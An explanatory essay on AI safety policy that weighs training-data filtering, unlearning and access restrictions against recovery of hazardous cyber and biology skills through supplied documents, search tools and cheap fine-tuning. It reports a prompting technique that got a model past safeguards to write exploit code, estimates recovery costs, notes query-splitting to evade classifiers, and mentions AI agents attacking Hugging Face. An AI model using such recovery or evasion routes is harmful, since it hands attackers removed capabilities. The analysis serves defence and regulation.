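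Cybersecurity is an especially hard case because attackers and defenders often do the same work. Both search programs for flaws, and a defender may need a working exploit to convince her employer that a flaw is serious before she writes a patch. Governments sometimes treat even the search for flaws as a risk. The Indian Express reports that draft Chinese export controls from October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

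Moonshot defends publishing the weights partly by arguing that this helps defenders, since more organisations could inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The argument is reasonable, but a filter that works would also make the model less useful to defenders, and one that fails would leave attackers with a more capable model. Giving approved users the full model, as Li and colleagues propose, would help a large security company more than the sole maintainer of a neglected program, who may not be approved.

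The conflict would be smaller if a developer could remove the skill of writing exploits and keep the skill of finding flaws. Moonshot's test can't show whether its filter did this, because the models received a hint and had to produce a working exploit, and a single score covers all the steps in between. It would be more useful to score the twin and the released model separately on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. If filtering mostly affected exploitation, defenders would lose relatively little.

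### What a partial loss is worth

A model that solves 81% of exploit tasks has not lost the capability. One can reply that safety measures rarely work perfectly, and that doubling the number of failures might still prevent some attacks. The value of those extra failures depends on how much each one hinders the attacker.

Suppose an attack needs five exploits of this difficulty, one after another, and the attacker gives the model three attempts at each. The unfiltered twin would succeed in all five with a probability of $0.905^5$, or about 61%, and the released model with a probability of $0.81^5$, or about 35%. The gap between the two models grows from 9.5 percentage points on one exploit to about 26 over all five.

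Now suppose the attacker can try as often as he likes. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With three attempts, Moonshot's results imply that $p$, the chance of success on each attempt, is about 54% for the twin and 43% for the released model. The attacker could then make up for the filter by giving the released model four or five attempts instead of three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the filter may have put some out of reach however many attempts the model gets, so the attacker would probably need more than that. Still, extra attempts may not cost much. AISI's median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra against a whole network cost $168.

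So the loss matters most where a failed attempt has consequences. An attacker developing an exploit on his own copy of Linux can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. On a live network, each failure risks setting off an alarm, and a model that fails twice as often gives defenders more chances to detect the attack.

The filter may also have delayed progress slightly. Moonshot released K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, and the filter removed about a sixth of the twin's gain over that period. If progress was steady, which it probably wasn't, that is a delay of roughly two weeks. Two weeks could help a company with an urgent patch to install, but it would achieve little for a regulator that had halted a model over its cyber skill.

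Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. It doesn't claim that the model is harmless. A resumption condition could use a similar relative standard, but the result would depend on how the models were compared. If a resumed model had to be no better at hacking than the best open model already available, K3.1 Pro would pass on Moonshot's test, where it scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but fail on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, where it scored 64% to the DeepSeek model's 57%. Colville adds that K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of Artificial Analysis's security questions on safety grounds, so whatever skill the filter left is available to anyone who can run the model.

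## Recovering removed knowledge from context and search

In-context recovery does not require changing the model's weights. A visitor who finds a memo containing the door code can paste the memo into the prompt, and the untaught model will repeat the code or use it in his next request.

A model can use knowledge missing from its weights if the prompt supplies it, because the model computes each new token from both its weights and the text in front of it. Pretraining teaches the general skill of finding a fact in a passage and using it, and filtering out virology data doesn't remove that skill. The user can supply the passage, or the software around the model can fetch it from a search tool or database and add it to the prompt. An *agent*, a model running in a loop with such tools, can retrieve text many times without help.

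### The UnUnlearning argument

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that unlearning can't by itself control what a model is used for. The paper, from Google DeepMind, is an argument and contains no experiment. It gives the name "ununlearning" to the return of removed knowledge through the prompt. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, the claim is that some prompt exists for which

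$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

With the right text in front of it, in other words, the unlearned model answers much as the original did.

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model has learned six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger, the model retains the concept of a cat, along with "big" and "striped", which are needed for zebras. A user can then reintroduce the tiger by describing a big, striped cat. The developer can't prevent this by removing the features without damaging the model's concept of a zebra. The researchers think weapons knowledge is similar, because it depends on chemistry that schoolchildren need.

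They also claim that no unlearning method can work better than never training the model on the material, and that even a model that never saw it can reason about a tiger once someone describes one. They conclude that developers also have to filter prompts and answers, although they expect filters to have limits too. An attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, and may learn from a refusal that he is on the right track. Shilov and colleagues accept that a model can use knowledge supplied to it, and present their removable model parts as one layer of defence among several.

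The tiger is an easy case, though, because its definition takes one line. Whether a model can rebuild something harder from what it kept depends on how well it reasons and how much help it gets. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes a test in which three models unlearned well-known algorithms and then had to solve problems that call for them. Without hints, there were 9 of the 20 algorithms that none of the models recovered. More detailed hints raised the success rate, and at one level of detail the unlearned version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, did better on average than the original had done without hints. An attacker who knows enough about a weapon to give useful hints may therefore not need the full document, though an attacker with that much knowledge is not quite a novice.

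### Open-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues tested in-context recovery on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers in WMDP's forget set. Each question had to have a single answer that experts would already know, and had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

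The filtered models did well on the open-book questions, where the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, prevented this.

This result goes against part of the UnUnlearning argument. A model can be safer than one that never saw the material if it is also bad at understanding text about the subject. Other unlearning methods have the same effect, usually by accident. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made two models unlearn facts about fictitious authors, then put those facts in the prompt and asked about them. All six unlearning methods made the models worse at answering from the prompt. With RMU, scores were below 0.05 out of 1, and in one example the answer was a single syllable repeated over and over.

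Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect because they have in mind people who want help with their own records or a book they own. They added a training term that rewards the unlearned model for answering as the original would when the facts are in the prompt. RMU's score rose to 0.99 on one model and 0.97 on the other. Across the three methods they repaired this way, scores for answers without the supplied facts changed by only two or three points on average. A developer can evidently choose whether a model that has forgotten a fact can still use it when a prompt supplies it. For weapons knowledge, a regulator might want the model to be unable to use it. That would leave some users worse off, such as a doctor who pastes in a paper about an outbreak and gets gibberish.

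None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested survived fine-tuning combined with supplied text. If documents supply the biological knowledge, the fine-tuning only has to undo the circuit breaking. In the same study, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to do that, so an attacker might need no hazardous training data. This is an inference from two separate experiments, but it suggests that an attacker with good documents would have less work to do than the filtered models' resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning implies.

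The open-book test is also a very easy test of reading, because each answer was in a short passage that O'Brien and colleagues had already picked out. It shows that a filtered model can understand a biology abstract, but not that the model could find the right papers, notice conflicts between them, or use them to make a plan.

### Agents that look things up

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the models find the text themselves. It used NPO to unlearn facts about famous people and the *Harry Potter* books in two small Qwen models, then gave the models tools such as web search and document retrieval. The scores below measure how much of the forgotten knowledge appeared in the answers. The last column is for models given further training meant to stop them from looking it up.

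| Forget set and model | Original | Original, with tools | Unlearned | Unlearned, with tools | Further training, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Books, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

Tools also raised the original models' scores, so the fairest comparison is between the original and unlearned models under the same conditions. On famous people, the unlearned model scored 13.1 points below the original without tools and 6.0 points below with them. On the books, tools reduced the gap from 28.2 points to 13.5 for one model and from 7.7 to 2.0 for the other. Search thus closed between half and three-quarters of the gap created by unlearning. The unlearned agents also tended to use their tools more on the removed subjects, presumably because they could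 no longer answer from memory.

The further training put the models in simulated environments with tools. It rewarded them for refusing or giving an uninformative answer, and penalised them for searching for the forgotten subject and, most heavily, for revealing the answer. This lowered the scores considerably, though they all stayed above that of the unlearned model without tools. The method is a kind of restriction, because the model learns to decline to look up something it could still find. The attacker in this study chooses the prompts and tools but doesn't retrain the model. An attacker who did retrain it could probably reverse the training, as with other refusals.

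Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, which tested three unlearning methods on two models with eight billion weights each. The facts to be forgotten were again about fictitious authors, and the models had a stored memory, a search tool or both. Memory raised the score on forgotten facts in five of six cases. With search alone, the average score on forgotten facts fell from 29.7% to 12.9%, but the score on facts the models were supposed to keep also fell, from 34.9% to 17.3%. One of the two models often returned an empty answer. These agents used search poorly, and a tester who checked only the forgotten facts could mistake that for successful unlearning.

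The memory result is also hard to interpret. The main text describes search pages covering all 200 authors, built from the same profiles as the memory, but a caption states that neither store has any record of the forgotten author. If the caption is right, the models can't have recovered the facts from memory, and their scores may have risen because the answers were better worded, since the measure counts words shared with the correct answer. Whichever description is right, the method that made one of the models forget most when it worked alone, with a score of 16.8%, had the highest score of the three methods, 36.9%, once that model had both memory and search. A low score for the model alone is therefore a poor guide to how the product people use will perform.

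All of these experiments used unlearned models and harmless facts. The closest case to a large filtered model with a web browser is OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open model from 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by training it on biology tasks with a browser. They included the browser because earlier work at OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improves scores on tests of biological risk. The model improved on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing, but it still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

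The browsing result is weak evidence about models that lack the relevant knowledge. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way, and the two did about equally well in biology. The cuts to gpt-oss's data probably left it with most of its biology knowledge, so browsing had less to restore.

### Whether someone with the document needs the model

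O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to these concerns. If a search tool can find the hazardous text, a person can find it too, so the model adds little.

This argument is persuasive when the hazard is a single fact, because someone who already has the document containing it doesn't need a model to read it to them. It is less persuasive when they also have to understand the document, combine it with others and work out why their first attempt failed.

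Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much models help people who already have the internet. Their 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, and others also had several leading models of mid-2025. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices apparently didn't make full use of the models' abilities.

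Both groups could search the web, so access to documents can't explain the difference. But the models' weights contained a lot of biological knowledge, and the study can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the models' skill at explaining and troubleshooting. A cleaner experiment would give every novice the same papers, then compare those who had a filtered model, an unfiltered model or no model. Zhang and colleagues did part of this in one virology task, where every novice received the key paper, but the models in that task were unfiltered too. People could also solve all the problems at a computer, and success at them may not carry over to a laboratory.

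The objection looks weaker in cybersecurity. Moonshot's exploit test gave Kimi K3.1 Pro the source code and a hint, and the model passed most of the test despite the filter. Many people could not write the exploits from the same material.

Speed also matters, and longer prompts let a model take in more material at once. Some current models accept about a million tokens, enough for about 160 documents from WMDP's biology forget set, which average roughly 6,200 tokens each. A person who spent an hour on each document would need four working weeks to read them.

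Those 160 documents are less than 1% of the forget set, but an agent with a search tool doesn't need the rest. It can fetch a few papers for each step as it works, provided they are online. This weakens the argument that good data is the attacker's main obstacle, although the argument still holds for knowledge that is hard to find. A filtered model may also be a poor researcher, because it might not know which terms to search for or notice that a source is wrong. None of the experiments so far has tested this.

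### A locked database for trusted users

Supplying removed knowledge in context can undermine the safeguard, but O'Brien and colleagues note in a footnote that this weakness could be useful for closed models. A developer could train a model without knowledge of hazardous biology, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for approved users, such as a vaccine researcher.

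If the hazardous material is kept outside the weights, all users can share one model that lacks it. The developer has no second, fully capable set of weights to guard, unlike in Li and colleagues' proposal, and a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get the hazardous material. The developer can also withdraw a user's access, correct an entry or record who looked up what without retraining the model.

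*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) presents a related design, in which models keep facts in a database from the start. A program first marks simple facts in the training text and copies them into the database. The model then learns to write a query at those points, but training never adjusts the weights to predict the value that comes back, which discourages memorising. Rathi and Radford's loss masking does much the same for medical terms. In use, the model pauses mid-sentence to look up the fact. A later project, *Co-LMLM* (2026), points out that the lookups depend on brittle text queries and that facts have to fit a pattern of subject, relation and object. A procedure for growing a virus in cell culture doesn't fit that pattern as easily as a fact like the capital of France.

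A locked database also conflicts with circuit breaking, the best defence against supplied text. Circuit breaking would stop the model from using a paper that an unapproved user pastes in, but it would also stop the model from reading the database to an approved researcher. Without circuit breaking, the model could help the researcher, but it could also help anyone who supplies their own documents. The developer could run two versions, one with circuit breaking and one without. Or it could run the version without circuit breaking for everyone and screen what unapproved users put into the prompt, though safety would then depend on a classifier again.

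## Public weights and the cost of recovery

A locked database, a classifier on prompts and a list of approved users protect a model only while the developer runs it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards. The safety of a published model therefore depends on which hazardous capabilities its weights lack and how much it costs to restore them.

### What publication takes away

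AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer that publishes a model permanently gives up the power to monitor its use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw it. Licences do little to make up for this. Kimi K3's licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even a licence that banned retraining would do little to stop someone already planning a crime.

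Attackers can also try as often as they like. When a developer finds out about a flaw in a hosted model's safeguards, it can fix the flaw for every user at once. A published model stays as it was on the day of release, while computing gets cheaper and attackers learn new techniques. Only one attacker has to succeed, because whoever restores a removed capability can publish the restored weights, and anyone who downloads them gets the capability without repeating the work.

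Theft of closed weights has much the same effect as releasing them publicly. The thief can run the model without its classifiers and retrain it in private, and the developer may not know. Removal has an advantage over restriction here, because a filtered model would still need retraining, while a restricted model such as Fable 5 would have the full capability from the start. But anyone able to steal weights from a leading developer can probably afford to retrain a model.

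Open weights also have benefits. AISI mentions that people can run open models privately, adapt them, and rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A regulator that allowed a halted model to return only in closed form would give up some of these benefits.

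### Filtering viruses out of protein models

The best measurements of recovery cost across model sizes come from biology. Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, studied *protein language models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn to guess hidden letters in these strings. This teaches them which changes a protein can tolerate, which helps vaccine designers and might help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Developers usually publish the models' weights.

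Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 50 million protein sequences. They used several filters. The narrowest excluded proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data. The broadest excluded all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, about 4.8%.

At every size, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at guessing hidden letters in viral proteins, and the gap grew with size. On other proteins, they were about as good. Maiwald and colleagues also had the models predict which mutations a protein would tolerate, and compared the predictions with laboratory results on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version but only 0.071 for a version trained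 without any viral proteins. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. A developer would want this result, because filtering limited the larger models' gains on viral proteins while leaving their gains on other proteins about the same.

The loss was uneven, though. In the largest model, about three-quarters of the loss in guessing letters came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Retroviruses were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the filter had harmed predictions about mutations. A filter could therefore reduce average performance across all viruses while having almost no effect on the virus that most worries a regulator.

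They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had excluded, and measured how much computing each needed to guess letters as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The costs assume $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU (a type of chip used to train AI models). Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar range for the largest model, and the costs in the other two rows are based on the same rates.

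| Weights | Computing (exaFLOPs) | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.2–0.4 | about $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 3.4–3.8 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 | $47–79 |

Recovery was nearly complete and always used less than half a percent as many tokens as the original training. A few scores stayed below those of the unfiltered models, and the 650-million-weight model got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of its gain on viral ones. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest restored model further on laboratory data, it performed almost exactly like an unfiltered one.

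The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and stopped after 150,000 steps, whereas the original models of this design were trained for 500,000. The effect of the filter was still growing at that point, so a fully trained model might have more to recover. The scores measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody has yet established how such scores relate to the risk of an attack.

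### Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version on 110 viruses that infect humans.

Fine-tuning Evo 2 recovered some of the missing ability. One test asked the model to identify mutations that help a virus escape the immune system, using a virus absent from both the original training data and the fine-tuning data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fine-tuning raised the model's score from about 0.5 to 0.59. A tool built specifically for the task scored 0.8. The fine-tuned model also predicted the genomes of 12 viruses it had not seen slightly better than a control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria,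 but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results may understate what an attacker could do, because Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once and didn't test its ability to design new sequences. They also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, as Maiwald and colleagues note. A score of 0.59 could therefore reflect recovery of most of the ability that the filter removed, or only a little of it.

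*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives costs for the same model, Evo 2. After 0.72 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, about $3 at $4 an hour, the model could predict the DNA of a virus species it had never seen as well as it predicted harmless DNA, provided the fine-tuning data included close relatives. A longer run of 28.9 GPU-hours, or about $116, raised its agreement with laboratory measurements of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a protein model trained without a filter. Even before fine-tuning, the filtered model's activations carried some information about mutations and virulence, so the filter had evidently left part of the capability in the weights.

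Recovery worked less well when the fine-tuning data came only from more distant relatives. When Wei and colleagues withheld a whole genus, the next level above a species, about 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the rest of its family improved prediction by roughly 20% in one case. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Viruses in the same genus resemble one another, so an attacker can do without some of the data but still needs data on something similar to the target.

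Maiwald and colleagues found the same kind of limit, since removing some viral families from the data had little effect on what their models learned about the others. They take this as support for controlling access to the data as well as the models. That might work for unpublished sequences, but it is too late for the viral proteins in their own experiment, which came from a public database.

### The arithmetic for larger models

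A language model with hundreds of times as many weights would cost more to retrain. A common rule of thumb for the computing that training takes is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of weights that process each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to make a prediction and another four to work out how the weight should change.

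In *Deep Ignorance*, the strongest attack fine-tuned a filtered model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8) \approx 1.26 \times 10^{19}$$

An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, and Maiwald and colleagues assume that training achieves 34% of that, or about 336 trillion. At that rate, the attack would take about 37,500 seconds, or a little over ten hours, on one GPU and cost $42 at $4 an hour.

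Maiwald and colleagues reach nearly the same figure using a different calculation. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer type of GPU. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total time for four fine-tuning runs, so a single run would take close to ten GPU-hours, or about $50 at $5 per GPU-hour. The model was originally trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used.

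For a model with a trillion active weights (those used to process a given token), the same calculation gives about 1,500 GPU-hours, or about $6,000. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token, so a model like Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights in total, may have far fewer active ones.

The $6,000 figure is an illustration that assumes a larger model needs no more tokens than a small one to recover what it lost. The protein study casts doubt on that assumption. Between 150 million and 650 million weights, the number of tokens needed rose two- to fourfold. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learn more from each step but start further behind. The trend above that size is less clear. From 650 million to 3 billion weights, the computing needed for recovery rose three- to sixfold, but each token took 4.1 times as much computing, so the number of tokens may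 hardly have changed.

Rathi and Radford found that larger language models need less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining. But that smaller share could still be a larger number of tokens if they trained their larger models on more text, as developers usually do. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text.

A model with a trillion active weights is about 145 times as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. If the tokens needed grow in proportion to the model's size, recovery would take 145 times as many, or 44 billion, and cost roughly $880,000. That cost would stop most individuals but not a government. However, 44 billion tokens is about 290 passes through WMDP's biology forget set. Repeating the same papers that many times would surely teach the model less and less, so the attacker might run out of useful text before running out of money.

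### Costs beyond computing

These estimates cover one successful run on data the attacker already has. Maiwald and colleagues state this condition for their $50 estimate, and add that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. Without a ready-made forget set, an attacker would also have to collect data and would probably need several training attempts. Ten failed runs on the trillion-weight model would add $60,000 to the $6,000 estimate.

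Lack of skill may become less of an obstacle because language models could help people remove safeguards from open biological models. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this as one way that language models could add to the danger. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

The largest models are also hard to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists a set-up that uses 64 or more AI chips. Fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it. But attackers can rent chips, and 64 of them can supply 1,500 GPU-hours in about a day. A rule that set a minimum recovery cost would have to specify whether the minimum includes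 data, staff and failed attempts, because computing may be the smallest expense.

### What a filtered open model adds

A low recovery cost matters less if attackers can already download an equally capable unfiltered model. On this view, a regulator should look at *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds to what is already available. There are fairly good measurements of what is already available for cyber attacks.

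*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, the unfiltered predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models. The two agencies tested K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights, and compared it with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model on cyber tasks. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The news site The Decoder reports the average ExploitBench score of the leading US models.

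| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best closed models. That may be enough for a patient attacker, because if attempts are independent and the true rate is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that an attempt of this length with GLM-5.2 costs $46, and at that price 22 attempts would cost about $1,000.

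The agencies call their results preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. The simulated network had a route deliberately built in for the attacker and no defenders, so K3 would presumably do worse against a well-run company. The agencies tested the US models with safeguards switched off, which the public can't do.

AISI has also measured the gap in months. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and a model almost seven months older on its simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The narrower gap may not last, because AISI measured it before any open model had matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen. K3's results suggest that open models were still well short of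 the leaders in July.

Other estimates vary with the model and the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches AISI's estimate of four months on cyber but puts the model about six months behind in overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on the newer GLM-5.3 and an index from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on general ability. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind across several fields.

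If a halted model returns as filtered open weights and someone can restore its hacking skill for a few thousand dollars, the added harm depends on how much better the restored model is than K3 and its rivals. A halt would most likely fall on one of the leading models. In July, those models could take full control of the target in about half the ExploitBench tasks, while no open model the agencies tested could do so in any. Publishing such a model would therefore give attackers a capability they didn't have. AISI estimates that they would have gained it anyway in four to seven months, so the marginal harm is the loss of those months, which AISI regards as time for defenders to prepare.

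That reasoning assumes that other developers keep publishing unfiltered models. If the halt also applied to them, open models would stop catching up, and the restored model might remain the best one available to attackers for years. The marginal-risk argument is therefore much stronger for a company acting under today's rules than for a regulator whose rules would change what everyone else publishes.

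The choice of baseline can also make a release look safer than it is. For example, Moonshot used the absolute frontier of cyber capability as its baseline for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That frontier consists of closed models, whose developers use classifiers to restrict access to the most dangerous skills. An open model could be less capable than these models and still be the most useful one an attacker can get.

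A regulator also cannot judge each release only against the last one. If ten successive models are each 5% more capable than the one before, no single release adds much, but the tenth is 63% more capable than the model that preceded the first. A fixed baseline, such as the best open model on the day the halt began, would avoid this problem, but it would look increasingly strict if developers elsewhere kept publishing.

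Even a weak filter may be worth having when a developer is going to publish a model anyway. Filtering adds little to the cost of training, and an attacker would have to collect data and fine-tune the model correctly to recover what was removed. Some would give up, and others might use an older model that needs no such work.

None of these lag figures applies to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests, and the wider indexes don't measure biological weapons capabilities separately. For specialised biological models, the relevant alternative may be a different kind of tool. On the immune-escape task, an attacker would have done better with the purpose-built tool than with the retrained Evo 2, although Black and colleagues note that a single retrained model might be useful for many tasks that narrow tools don't cover.

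## Leaving the capability in and restricting access to it

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can leave a hazardous capability in place and restrict who can use it. In 2026, Anthropic did this when it brought back Claude Fable 5 after a government halt, and OpenAI did the same when it released GPT-6 Astra after pausing some of its own work on the model. Neither company reports removing hazardous knowledge from the weights.

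### The layers around a restricted model

In the door-code example, the filtered model can recite the code, so the building's security depends on what stands between the model and the visitor. Developers use several safeguards at once because they expect each one to fail sometimes. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI have five main parts:

1. Refusal. The developer trains the model itself to decline hazardous requests.
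2. Classification. Safety classifiers check each request, and also check the answer. OpenAI adds classifiers that inspect the model's activations.
3. Fallback. At Anthropic, when a classifier flags a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model.
4. Monitoring. Software looks for patterns of misuse across conversations, sometimes after the event. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.
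5. Vetted access. Approved users get the same model with some of the safeguards relaxed.

A classifier has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look much like them. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into harmless ones, ambiguous ones such as looking for flaws in a program, and harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits. Its classifiers block the ambiguous and harmful requests, along with a *safety margin* of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin allows for classifier errors, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually only get help with a request in the margin.

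Restricting access burdens honest users, who send nearly all the requests. If one request in 10,000 is hazardous and the classifiers wrongly block 1% of the others, they will block about 100 harmless requests for every hazardous one they receive.

When the classifiers flag a harmless request by mistake, fallback limits the harm because the user still gets an answer from a fairly good model. But the safety of redirecting a hazardous request depends on how little the weaker model can help with it. Each time the developer upgrades the fallback model, a user whose requests the classifiers block gets more help than before.

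Developers can change a classifier without changing the model behind it, which is much faster than changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, for biology, the company writes rules about what to block and what to allow, prepares training examples that follow the rules, and trains the classifier on those examples.

### The halt and return of Claude Fable 5

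Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive covering both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

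The directive barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

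Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, as Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Mythos 5 was the less protected version, but the government could see who would be using it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended on classifiers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

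Anthropic kept the same underlying model and mainly added a new classifier, trained to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology.

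The halt lasted less than three weeks. That speed is an advantage of restricting access, since filtering the training data would have meant pretraining the model again.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is less informative than it sounds, because the wording is Anthropic's and the praise also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already got past. A regulator relying on such a test would need to publish what the testers tried, how long they spent and how often they succeeded.

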